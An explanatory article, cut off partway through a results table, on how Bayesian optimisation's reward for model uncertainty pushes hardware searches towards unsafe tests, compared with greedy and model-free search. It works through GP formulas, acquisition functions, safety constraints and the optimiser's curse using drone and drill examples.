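# Safety of exploration in Bayesian optimisation compared with search that ignores model uncertainty

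## Bayesian optimisation, unknown limits and what counts as a safe search

Bayesian optimisation (BO) is a method for finding the best input to an unknown function when each test of the function takes a lot of time or money. It uses a statistical model, refitted after each test, that predicts the function's value at every untested input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to work by Kushner in 1964 and dates its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned the gait of a walking robot.

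The usual Bayesian optimisation rules favour inputs where the uncertainty is large, because tests there can be very informative. A bad test in a computer simulation wastes only time, but on a drone, in a chemical reactor or with a patient it can do damage, so this preference becomes a hazard. Methods that ignore uncertainty may be more or less hazardous, depending on how they choose their tests and on what "safe" means.

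### A black box that can crash

Bayesian optimisation treats the function as a black box. The experimenter can choose an input x and measure the result, but has no formula for the function and no derivatives to show which direction increases it. The measurements are noisy, and there is money or time for only a few.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, studied a typical case, a small four-rotor drone. Its position controller multiplies the distance from the target by one number (a gain) and the velocity by another, then adds the two to get a desired pitch angle. In each test, the team set the two gains, commanded a one-metre move and scored five seconds of flight on position error, control effort and a few related quantities. They could not calculate the best gains because they had no model of the proprietary on-board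 controller that received the desired pitch. They searched a grid of 10,000 gain pairs, with both gains between −0.6 and 0.1, using 30 flights.

Some of those pairs make the drone crash. With the starting pair, −0.4 for both gains, the drone flew poorly but stably. Lower gains made it unstable, and positive gains, which the team deliberately left in the grid, were certain to cause a crash. An optimiser that starts without this knowledge has to learn the limit from the flights.

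In that study, the team required the flight score to stay above a minimum, reasoning that an unstable drone scores badly if the flight lasts long enough. But a controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot, or demand more than the system's input limits permit. A later paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), therefore models safety separately from performance. It uses an objective f(x), which the search tries to maximise, and one or more safety quantities g(x), such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight. A safety constraint requires g(x) to stay at or above a threshold h, and a test at an input that breaks this constraint is an unsafe evaluation.

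### The loop

De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2021), in *Greed is Good*, set out the standard procedure, which comes down to five steps.

1. Choose a few starting inputs spread over the search region, and test each of them.
2. Fit a surrogate model to all results so far. The surrogate is a cheap stand-in for the unknown function.
3. Compute an acquisition function from the surrogate, and find the input where it is highest. This score combines the predicted value with the uncertainty, and the part that rewards uncertainty is the exploration term.
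4. Run the real test at that input and add the result to the data.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget of tests runs out.

Step 3 may involve thousands of trial calculations, but it uses only the surrogate and puts no hardware at risk. Step 1 can put hardware at risk because its flights take place before any model exists. Stenger and colleagues recommend about four more starting inputs than there are parameters to tune, which would mean six flights for the two drone gains. If those flights cover a region that contains crashing gains, some of them may crash, whichever acquisition function is used later. Stenger and colleagues therefore make an exception to space-filling starts where the search has to be cautious or safe.

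Noise also affects the final choice. The best measured score may be partly due to luck, so they advise choosing the tested input with the best predicted value.

### Where μ and σ come from

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP); all but one of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed used one. In the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on GPs, Rasmussen and Williams define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the unknown function's values at different inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. In the common kernels, this covariance is high for neighbouring inputs and falls towards zero with distance. The length-scale sets how quickly it falls, and is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much.

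Suppose that n tests have given the measured values y, and that the model's prediction before any test (the prior mean) is zero everywhere. The predicted mean μ(x) and the variance σ²(x) at an untested input are then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested input, K is the n × n table of kernel values between the tested inputs themselves, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The standard deviation σ(x) is the square root of the second line.

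The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights that depend on how similar x is to each tested input. Away from the data, it returns to the prior mean, as *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains. The variance is k(x, x), the uncertainty before any test, minus a second term that measures how much the tests reduce the uncertainty at x. Far from every tested input, the entries of k(x) are close to zero, so the second term is also close to zero and σ returns almost to its prior value. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes this as a protection against overconfident conclusions from sparse data.

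Consider a model with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and the kernel exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart. After one noise-free measurement of 1.0, its predictions become less certain with distance from the measured point. At a distance of 0.5 it predicts 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47, and at a distance of 1 it predicts 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 2 it predicts 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is almost as uncertain as before the measurement.

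The measured values y appear in the formula for the mean and nowhere in the formula for the variance. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, stress the consequence: for fixed kernel settings, σ depends on where the tests took place and not on what they found. Had the single measurement been −3 instead of 1, the predictions around it would have dropped sharply and every σ would have stayed the same. A near-crash and a record flight at the same gains reduce the uncertainty equally. So σ measures ignorance, and evidence of danger has to enter through μ. (Refitting the kernel settings after each test does let the measured values influence σ indirectly.)

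### Three requirements that go by the name of safety

Constrained BO sets the weakest requirement: the search may break the constraint along the way, as long as the input it recommends at the end meets it. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller tuned to follow a target with as little energy as possible. The tracking error needs a limit because the best solution would otherwise be to set all gains to zero, but testing such a controller during the search wastes an experiment without harming anybody.

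*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) uses "feasibility constraint" for a limit that can be crossed without harm and "safety constraint" for one whose violation breaks equipment or kills someone. An input can satisfy one kind of constraint and violate the other. The mathematics is much the same for both, and a constrained BO algorithm has no check that stops an engineer from applying it to a limit that should never be crossed.

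Safe BO has the stricter requirement that every tested input, including the first, meet the constraint, as when a reactor must never exceed a critical temperature. Since g is unknown, safety can only be guaranteed with some probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues require the constraints to hold with high probability over the whole sequence of experiments. This is much harder than making each test 99% safe, because thirty independent tests, each with a 1% risk, together carry a 26% chance of at least one failure. Safe BO also needs a safe seed, an input known to be safe before the search begins, such as the drone's poor but stable starting gains. The search may never reach the best safe input if no path of certifiably safe tests leads there from the seed.

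A fixed allowance of failures lies between these two. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) addresses problems that permit at most B violations in T tests. One example is an industrial drill, where a few bad settings may break drill bits but the search can learn to drill faster. If B = 0, every test must be safe. If B is as large as T, the allowance never runs out and only the final answer matters. Intermediate values call for a different strategy, because methods built for zero failures leave the allowance unused and can miss better safe regions elsewhere, while ordinary constrained methods don't count failures and may fail many times. Kim and colleagues consider an algorithm to have failed once it uses up the allowance, and it cannot continue.

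A failed test may also be less informative than a successful one. If the operator has to abort a flight, the only data may be the fact of the crash, with no score. Stenger and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, called crash constraints, because a GP fitted to scores cannot directly use a test that has no score.

Most searches on hardware have imposed none of these requirements. Of the 110 studies in their review, 57 used plain BO, 16 used safe exploration, 10 handled unknown constraints and 5 handled crashes, with some studies in more than one group. The searches that used plain BO may still have been safe, because engineers often use their knowledge of a machine to choose the search region beforehand, and a region without dangerous settings needs no further protection.

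### Two ways of ignoring uncertainty

Uncertainty-ignoring search is any method that chooses its next test without an estimate of model uncertainty. The label covers two very different groups.

Greedy search follows the same loop as BO, except that step 3 ignores σ and picks the input with the best predicted mean. De Ath and colleagues describe it as a standard BO rule with the weight on uncertainty set to zero. The surrogate can be any regression model that predicts a value, not just a GP.

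Model-free search uses no surrogate of the function. Random search picks inputs at random, and Sobol sampling spreads them evenly over the region. A simplex method keeps a small cluster of tested points (a triangle, for two gains) and typically replaces the worst with a point on the opposite side of the others. Evolutionary algorithms alter and recombine the best inputs found so far; Kim and colleagues note that the basic versions consider neither the expected value nor the uncertainty of a new candidate before testing it. Gradient methods estimate the slope, often from several tests at almost the same input, and take a step uphill.

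Some model-free methods use a probability distribution, which can be mistaken for model uncertainty. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, draws its candidates from a normal distribution and adjusts the spread as it goes. That spread describes where the algorithm samples, not how far a prediction of f or g might be wrong.

The next test in greedy search depends on the shape of a surface fitted over the whole region, while in model-free search it depends on a sampling or stepping rule. Evidence that one method is safe does not show that the other is safe.

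### Three candidates for the next test

Suppose that a search has made several tests, that the best value seen so far is 1.0, and that the safety threshold h is −0.5. Three untested inputs are candidates for the next test. The objective f and the safety quantity g each have their own GP, but for brevity both models give the same μ and σ at each candidate. The chance that a candidate is unsafe is the part of the Gaussian distribution for g(x) that lies below h:

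P(g(x) < h) = Φ((h − μ(x)) / σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Candidate | Position | μ | σ | Distance from μ down to h | Chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | near the data | 1.0 | 0.1 | 15 standard deviations | about 0 |
| B | further off | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.25 standard deviations | 0.06% |
| C | far away | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 standard deviations | 31% |

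C's figures are still the prior mean of 0 and prior standard deviation of 1 that the model had before any test. Its 31% therefore reflects a lack of evidence about C rather than evidence of danger, and it depends heavily on the prior. An engineer who had set the prior mean of g to −1, believing that untried settings are usually bad, would get 69% for the same input.

The table also leaves out measurement noise. This is correct if safety depends on the underlying value of g, but it understates the risk if a single bad reading counts as a failure, as in Stenger and colleagues' definition of safe BO. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise B's figure from 0.06% to about 0.5%.

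How much these risks matter depends on the requirement and the number of tests. Thirty independent tests at inputs like B have a 1.7% chance of producing at least one unsafe evaluation. Ten tests at inputs like C would produce three failures on average, enough to use up an allowance of three.

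## How the exploration term sends search into unknown regions

Candidate C in the table above has the lowest predicted value and by far the highest chance of being unsafe. Upper confidence bound and expected improvement, two of the most popular acquisition functions, would still select it for the next test because both raise a candidate's score when its σ is large.

### Upper confidence bound

The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted mean:

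UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The confidence multiplier β sets how many standard deviations UCB adds to the predicted mean. (Several papers write the multiplier as √β, but the figures below always give the multiplier itself.) With β = 2, f(x) has only a 2% chance under the model of exceeding the score, so UCB ranks inputs by how good they could plausibly be. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which proved the first convergence rates for this rule, describes the score as an upper quantile of the model's prediction.

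With β = 2, A scores 1.0 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, B scores 1.6 and C scores 2.0. C's predicted mean is zero, so its entire score comes from its uncertainty. A scores highest when β is below 0.67, B when β is between 0.67 and 1.33, and C when β is above 1.33.

### Expected improvement

Expected improvement (EI) scores an input by how much, on average, it would beat the best value so far, f*. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, derives it by supposing that one test remains, after which the experimenter will use the best input found. If the test at x gives more than f*, the gain is f(x) − f*. Otherwise the experimenter uses the earlier best input and gains nothing, so the improvement is max(0, f(x) − f*).

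To average this, write the model's prediction as f(x) = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal variable, and let s = (μ − f*)/σ. The improvement is positive whenever z is above −s, so its average is

EI(x) = ∫₋ₛ^∞ (μ − f* + σz) φ(z) dz = (μ − f*) Φ(s) + σφ(s)

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral splits into two parts. The constant μ − f* is multiplied by the probability that z exceeds −s, which is Φ(s), and σ is multiplied by the integral of zφ(z) over the same range, which is φ(s).

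For C, s = −1 and EI = −0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083. EI is 0.079 for B and 0.040 for A, so C again ranks first, narrowly ahead of B.

Neither formula contains the safety quantity g or any penalty for failure. EI also ignores how far a result falls below the best value so far, so tests that return 0.99 and −3 both count as zero improvement. Greater uncertainty makes very good and very bad results more likely, but only the very good ones affect the EI score. Subtracting a penalty as small as 0.014 times the chance of an unsafe evaluation would be enough to move EI's choice from C to B. UCB would need a multiplier of about 1.3, because its scores for the two candidates are further apart.

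### Probability of improvement and Thompson sampling

Probability of improvement (PI), which Kushner proposed in 1964, scores an input by its chance of beating f* by any amount, which is Φ(s). This chance is 50% for A, 31% for B and 16% for C, so PI chooses A, the safest of the three. Because PI favours tiny, near-certain gains, users often require a minimum improvement ξ (xi), which changes the score to Φ((μ − f* − ξ)/σ). In the example, PI chooses B when ξ is 0.1 and C when ξ is 0.5.

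*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) quotes a warning from the statistician Donald Jones about sensitivity to the margin. If the margin is too small, the search tests almost everything around the current best point before moving on, and if it is too large, the search ranges too widely and is slow to refine good solutions. Kushner recommended starting with a fairly large margin and shrinking it towards zero. On a machine that can break, this schedule puts the most exploratory tests at the start, when the model has the least data.

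Thompson sampling draws a random function from the GP, consistent with the results so far, and tests the input where that function is highest. *Unbounded Bayesian Optimization via Regularization* (2015) explains that an input's chance of being selected is therefore the model's probability that it is the best. The table gives these chances for the three candidates, assuming their values are independent.

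| Candidate | UCB (β = 2) | EI | PI (no margin) | Chance of selection by Thompson sampling | Chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.040 | 50% | 58% | about 0 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.079 | 31% | 28% | 0.06% |
| C | 2.0 | 0.083 | 16% | 14% | 31% |

If the models of f and g are also independent, Thompson sampling has about a 4% chance of making an unsafe evaluation on this step, compared with 31% for UCB and EI. That advantage depends on having only one candidate like C. A real search region may contain many distant inputs, each of which could draw a high value. With twenty independent candidates like C, there is a 97% chance that at least one draws a value above 1.0, the predicted mean of A.

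### How each score changes with σ

De Ath and colleagues compare the rules by holding the predicted mean fixed and differentiating each score with respect to σ:

∂UCB/∂σ = β

∂EI/∂σ = φ(s)

∂PI/∂σ = −sφ(s)/σ

(They print the third without the division by σ, which does not affect its sign.)

Each extra unit of uncertainty adds a positive constant, β, to the upper confidence bound (UCB) score, however bad the predicted mean. Expected improvement also always rises with uncertainty, because its derivative with respect to uncertainty is a normal density, which never reaches zero. If two inputs have the same predicted mean, both rules therefore choose the one with the more uncertain prediction.

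EI's reward for uncertainty shrinks as an input looks worse. The derivative is 0.40 at A and 0.24 at C, and would be only 0.0001 at an input whose mean was four standard deviations below the best value. EI therefore abandons regions that look clearly bad sooner than UCB does. In a one-dimensional example from Brochu and colleagues, EI ignores a region once improvement there is unlikely, while UCB continues to explore it.

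Extra uncertainty raises PI when the predicted mean is below f*, but lowers it when the mean is above f*. For example, if f* is 1 and two inputs both have a predicted mean of 1.2, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, their PI scores are 98% and 69%. PI therefore chooses the more certain input, whereas EI scores them 0.20 and 0.28 and chooses the less certain one.

PI favours certainty about f, not g, so it is not a safety rule. It may still reduce risk indirectly, because inputs close to earlier tests usually have a low σ in the models of both f and g.

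EI's exploration term is harder to remove than UCB's. Setting β to zero in UCB leaves greedy search. De Ath and colleagues show that deleting σφ(s), the apparent exploration term in EI, instead leaves a rule that gives a higher score to the more certain of two inputs with the same mean, whereas greedy search would score them equally.

### Larger multipliers, shorter length-scales and more dimensions

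The convergence proofs for UCB use large multipliers. For a finite set of inputs, the multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues use is

√(2 log(|D| t² π² / 6δ))

where |D| is the number of inputs, t is the number of the current test and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For the drone's grid of 10,000 gain pairs and δ = 0.1, this gives 4.9 on the first flight and 6.1 on the thirtieth. A multiplier of 4.9 would give C a score of 4.9, compared with 2.8 for B and 1.5 for A. More parameters mean more inputs, so the multiplier also rises with dimension. With six parameters and 100 settings for each, it would start at 7.8.

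These values follow from what the proof requires. *Mastering the exploration-exploitation trade-off in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) quotes earlier work by Berk and colleagues, who argue that the schedule explores too much in practice because it is designed to bound total losses. Srinivas and colleagues themselves got better results on synthetic functions after dividing the quantity under the square root by five. The same change would reduce the drone's multiplier to between 2.2 and 2.7.

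If the multiplier grows without limit, even an input that is predicted to perform very badly will eventually have the highest score. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) point out in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* that UCB will then sample every point of a finite grid. The search will therefore eventually test any unsafe inputs in the grid. Thirty flights on a grid of 10,000 pairs are far too few for that, but an automated search that runs for months on a small grid could test every point.

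Small multipliers also have a drawback. *BoLT* (2026), a benchmark of expensive tuning problems for language models, compared several fixed multipliers and found that smaller ones made faster early progress but tended to stall at worse solutions. Larger ones were slower but usually reached better solutions. However, *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (2023) proves that UCB falls short of the best achievable rate if its optimism grows as a power of the number of tests.

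The length-scale determines how much of the region remains unknown. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) note in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* that a test at a corner reduces the variance only within roughly one length-scale. In a box with sides of length 1 and a length-scale of 0.2, one test per length-scale in each direction would take 25 tests in two dimensions and more than 15,000 in six. With an ordinary budget, most of a six-dimensional region would still have a σ close to its prior value, as C does.

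### Edges and corners

Uncertainty is usually highest at the edges of the search region. Bånkestad and colleagues attribute this to geometry. Tests reduce uncertainty at nearby inputs. An input in the middle of the region can have tests on all sides, but one on an edge can have them only on the inner side, because the search never tests beyond the edge. At a corner, only a quarter of the surrounding neighbourhood lies inside a two-dimensional region, and only an eighth inside a three-dimensional one.

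Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, measured how strongly this affects the choice of tests. Their functions had equally shaped minima near a corner, near a face, in the interior and, in three or more dimensions, near an edge. They varied which minimum was deepest and searched using the minimising version of UCB with a multiplier of 4. In three dimensions, 60% of the first five tests after the starting design were in the corners, which made up 2.5% of the volume, and 2% were in the interior, which made up 35%. The corners' share of early tests was 55% in two dimensions and 72% in four, and it hardly depended on which minimum was deepest.

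The multiplier made a large difference. At a multiplier of 1, 86% to 93% of the tests were at the point greedy search would have chosen, and the preference for corners had little effect. Shorter length-scales leave more of the region unknown, but they weakened this preference because they make the interior uncertain as well. In three dimensions, a version with a shorter, fitted length-scale tested corners at 8 times their share of the volume, compared with 24 times for the version with a fixed length-scale.

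Testing corners is useful when the optimum is there. In three dimensions, the standard rule reached a corner optimum in 83% of runs, while versions that corrected for the bias did so in 17% to 33%. For an interior optimum, the standard rule succeeded in 19% of runs and the corrected versions in 50% to 69%.

Whether the corners of the search region are safe depends on how the engineer set the region's bounds. On the drone's grid, positive gains cause a crash and the lowest gains make the drone unstable. If one positive gain is enough for a crash, three of the four corners cause one, and the fourth combines the two lowest gains. A UCB search that began with the corners would have started with some of the worst settings on the grid.

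EI behaves the same way. Cheon and colleagues ran it on a three-dimensional grid of 1,331 points, using a GP with exactly the right kernel to rule out modelling errors. In the three runs they plotted, each with a single starting test, EI tended to visit the corners farthest from that test before it turned inward. With one starting test, it took an average of about 94 tests in total to find the optimum, compared with about 76 with 16 random starting tests and about 81 with 35. They therefore recommend a generous number of starting tests. On hardware that can break, this replaces risky corner tests with random tests that are also risky.

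Thompson sampling was the exception in their experiments, which covered three and four dimensions. The maximum of a randomly drawn function is usually in the interior. The number of starting tests made almost no difference to Thompson sampling's total cost, but that total was higher than for the other rules.

Another remedy changes the model. *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) adds artificial data to the GP indicating that the function gets worse towards the edges, so the search runs fewer tests there. The method assumes that the optimum is in the interior and uses no information about hazards, so it makes a search safer only if the dangerous settings happen to be near the edges.

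### Measuring how far a search spreads

*Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of how widely a search spreads its tests. The first is the length of the shortest round trip through all the tested points, which is long if they are far apart. The second is the entropy of the points, which is estimated from the distances between neighbouring points and is high when they cover the region evenly. The entropy estimate is unreliable in high dimensions, so the paper uses it only up to 20 dimensions.

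They applied these measures to nine benchmark problems. Four were synthetic functions with 2 to 8 dimensions, and five were more realistic tasks, such as robot pushing and vehicle design, with 8 to 180 dimensions. Each search began with 10 random tests and continued for 200 more on the synthetic functions or 1,000 more on the realistic tasks. As a check, they ran UCB with multipliers of about 0.3, 1 and 2.2, and both measures ranked the three in the expected order.

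PI and UCB with a multiplier of 1 spread their tests the least on the synthetic functions. EI spread them more widely, and the knowledge gradient, a rule that also accounts for how a test would improve the model's later recommendation, spread them more widely than EI. Max-value entropy search, which picks tests that should reveal the most about the height of the optimum, spread them slightly less than the knowledge gradient. Thompson sampling was similar to EI on low-dimensional problems, but on high-dimensional ones it initially spread its tests more widely than random search. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute this to the vast uncertain areas in high-dimensional spaces, where random draws from the model can peak almost anywhere.

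In low dimensions, EI explored more than UCB with a multiplier of 1, but in high dimensions it did not. So a high-dimensional search does not always explore more widely, even though much more of its region is unknown.

EI explored more with batches of 8 than with single tests, and more still with batches of 32. The algorithm chooses all the tests in a batch before it sees any of their results, so it has to spread them out to avoid duplication. Batches have another drawback on a physical system, because the rest of the batch may already be running when the first test reveals a danger.

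Trust regions, which confine the next test to a smaller box around the best input so far, instead reduced the spread for every acquisition function the team tried them with, but they did not reliably improve the results. On the synthetic functions, EI with a trust region was one of the worst variants of EI. Changing only some of the best input's coordinates at a time, which also keeps the search close to that input, reduced the spread about as much and gave the best results.

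The comparison also included CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that uses no model of the function. On the synthetic functions, CMA-ES eventually spread its tests more widely than EI, UCB with a multiplier of 1, and even Thompson sampling. A search that ignores model uncertainty can therefore explore more widely than one that rewards it.

Neither measure counts unsafe evaluations. A wide spread will find more dangerous settings if they are in places the search has not tested, but even random search is safe if every setting in the region is harmless. A narrow spread can also be dangerous. Suppose a drill works fastest just below the speed at which its bits break. A search that stays close to the best speed so far may cross that limit repeatedly, while both measures stay low because its tests are close together.

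### The case for exploring

Exploration gives a search a way out of local optima. If the search has settled on a minor peak and the model underestimates a better one elsewhere, a greedy rule that uses only the predicted mean may never collect the data that would correct the model. Srinivas and colleagues describe this rule as "too greedy too soon". In one of their experiments, the task was to find the warmest of 46 temperature sensors in a building. Across 2,000 versions of the problem, UCB and EI clearly outperformed the rules that used only the mean or only the variance.

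Their proof uses a β large enough that, with high probability, the true function stays within β standard deviations of the predicted mean at every input throughout the search. When this holds, the upper bound at the true optimum is at least as high as the optimum's true value. UCB tests the input x with the highest upper bound, so μ(x) + βσ(x) is also at least as high as the optimum's true value. The true value at x can't be lower than μ(x) − βσ(x), so it falls short of the optimum by at most 2βσ(x).

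A test can therefore be very disappointing only where the uncertainty was large, and such a test removes much of that uncertainty. As the model learns the function, large shortfalls become rarer and the average shortfall tends to zero. The argument fails for greedy search, because a high predicted mean at x does not limit how good an uncertain input elsewhere might be. De Ath and colleagues note that EI also provably converges under certain conditions, whereas greedy search can get stuck. However, they found mostly greedy methods to be competitive in practice.

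Some assumption about the function is necessary. de Freitas and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, which nobody can maximise without testing every point. A GP avoids this by assuming that nearby inputs have similar values, so the search can rule out a region after a few tests, though it still has to make those tests.

UCB's guarantee covers only the average shortfall in f. A crash counts as one poor result, which later good results can outweigh, so the guarantee allows many crashes as long as they become a shrinking share of the tests. That is acceptable in a simulation, but with a single drone the first crash may end the search.

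## Where search goes when it ignores uncertainty

In the earlier example, greedy search picks candidate A, which has the best predicted mean and almost no chance of being unsafe, while UCB and EI pick C, which has a 31% chance of being unsafe. Ignoring uncertainty is much safer for this one choice. But A has a high predicted mean because earlier tests near it went well. If the earlier tests go badly, greedy search can move as far from its data as any exploratory rule.

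### When greedy search leaves its data

A bad first result can send greedy search far from it, because a GP's predicted mean returns to the prior mean far from the data. Suppose the measurement in the earlier one-point example had been −1 instead of 1. The predicted mean would then be −0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and −0.01 at a distance of 3. It keeps rising with distance, so greedy search would test the point farthest from the measurement. Uncertainty also rises with distance, so a rule that maximised only σ would choose the same point.

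A search that starts from a safe seed can easily begin this way, because a safe seed often performs badly without doing harm, like the drone's first pair of gains. Suppose the seed's performance is f = −1 and its safety quantity is g = 1, which is comfortably safe. At a distance of 3 from the seed, the model of g has also returned almost to its prior, and the chance of an unsafe evaluation is about 30%, nearly the same as for C. Greedy search takes that risk because its model of f predicts nothing near the seed that is good enough to keep it there.

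Scores are often all negative, as when a team maximises the negative of an error. A prior mean of zero then amounts to predicting a perfect result in every untested region. The usual remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, as De Ath and colleagues did. The prior mean then equals the average score so far, so untested regions no longer look better than the best tests. An engineer can also set the prior mean well below any likely score, which keeps greedy search close to its better results.

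Many other surrogates have no prior mean to return to. A polynomial, for example, continues its trend beyond the data. If a drill removes 1, 2 and 3 units of rock at speeds 1, 2 and 3, a straight line through these results predicts 10 units at speed 10, and greedy search will test speed 10 next if the search region includes it. *Quantifying uncertainty with ensembles of surrogates for blackbox optimization* (Audet, Le Digabel and Saltet, 2021) lists polynomials, radial basis functions and support vector machines among the common surrogates, and notes that models become less accurate away from the tested inputs. These kinds of models normally return a prediction without a σ, so the search cannot distinguish a well-supported prediction from a guess.

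One remedy is to fit several models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. The method mainly compares whether the models rise and fall together. Two models that do so would lead to the same next test even if their predicted values were very different, so that difference does not affect the search.

### The optimiser's curse

Even a model that overestimates as often as it underestimates will mislead a search that picks its highest prediction. Inputs with overestimated values are more likely to be picked, so the chosen input's true value tends to be lower than predicted. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, named in a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. An Effective Altruism Forum article, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and each has an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate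 averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

In such cases, the average disappointment is the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by the expected maximum of N standard normal variables (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026). That maximum is 1.5 for 10 options and 2.0 for 30. For the drone's 10,000 gain pairs it would be 3.9 if the errors were independent, but neighbouring predictions share much of their error, so the real figure would be lower. The expected disappointment also shrinks as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

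A GP partly protects against over-optimistic predictions at the greedy choice, because it pulls each prediction towards the prior mean where the evidence is weak. If the prior and the kernel are right, the true value at the greedy choice equals its predicted mean on average. This guarantee does not hold if the kernel is wrong, or for a polynomial fitted by ordinary least squares.

More data does not remove the winner's curse if the model has the wrong shape. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with an outcome that rises in a straight line as the setting t increases from 0, peaks shortly before t = 1 and drops to zero at t = 1. They fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited data spread evenly over the whole range. If the peak is 1.0 at t = 0.9, the fitted line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 0.95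 but the true outcome is 0. The line's typical error over the whole range is only 0.18. Moving the peak to t = 0.99 cuts the typical error to 0.06, but the prediction at t = 1 rises to 0.995 while the true outcome there stays at 0.

The performance of a machine that works best just before it fails has this shape. Greedy search with the straight-line model would go directly to t = 1, and the engineer would have no warning because the model's average accuracy is good. The data cover the entire range, so the error in this example comes from the model's inability to represent the drop, not from extrapolation.

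Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using artificial data in which no assignment could improve average employment over a random one. A standard method, which fitted a model, optimised the assignment and then evaluated the result using modelled outcomes, gave estimated gains of around 60%.

In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier impossibility proofs that, for some families of functions, a reasonable number of random samples is enough to learn a model that is accurate almost everywhere, but no algorithm can use those samples to find a good optimum. The small region the model gets wrong can contain the optimum. They prove that, for several kinds of problem, accuracy along the path the optimiser follows is enough for optimisation.

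### Designs that exploit the model's errors

The clearest measurements come from offline model-based optimisation, in which engineers must propose new designs from a fixed set of past results, without testing any along the way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* and call its central problem "objective hacking", in which the optimiser finds designs outside the data that the model predicts will perform better than they really do.

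*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on seven tasks. The simplest method trained a neural network on past designs, then changed a design step by step to raise the network's prediction. Each method submitted its 128 most promising designs, and its score was the true value of the best one, averaged over eight trials.

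On a task with 60 parameters that define a simulated robot's body, the best design in the data scored 0.565, while the best of 128 designs proposed by plain gradient ascent scored 0.293. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the score to 0.445, and using the lowest of their predictions raised it to 0.479, still below the best design in the data. However, gradient ascent beat the best design in the data on five of the seven tasks. On one of them, a search for DNA sequences that bind a protein, it scored 0.977 against 0.439.

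Trabucco and colleagues propose conservative objective models, a method that searches for the overestimates during training. It takes 50 steps uphill on the current model from known designs and penalises high predictions at the points it reaches. A matching term keeps predictions high on the known designs, so that the model does not underestimate everywhere. This was the only method in the comparison to beat the best known design on all seven tasks. It makes the predicted mean itself conservative and does not compute σ.

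Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that an offline search, unlike an online one, often avoids uncertain inputs because it cannot correct a mistake. Greedy search on a real machine can correct a mistake, but only by testing the overestimated input, getting a bad result and refitting the model. On the drone, that bad result may be a crash, whereas in a simulation it only uses up one run.

### How greedy search performs against expected improvement

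De Ath and colleagues tested greedy search on ten functions with 1 to 10 inputs. They ran each search 51 times, with 250 tests per run, including two starting tests per input. They also tested ε-greedy search, which makes a random choice with probability ε (epsilon), here 10%, and the greedy choice otherwise. One version draws the random test from the whole region. The other draws it from the points that no other point beats on both μ and σ, so it uses uncertainty, but only on about one step in ten.

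The table covers the functions with one or two inputs on which greedy search most clearly matched EI or failed. It gives the median distance from the best possible value. The last column uses the version that draws from the whole region.

| Function | Inputs | Evenly spread tests | EI | Greedy | 90% greedy, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.13 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
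| BraninForrester | 2 | 0.46 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
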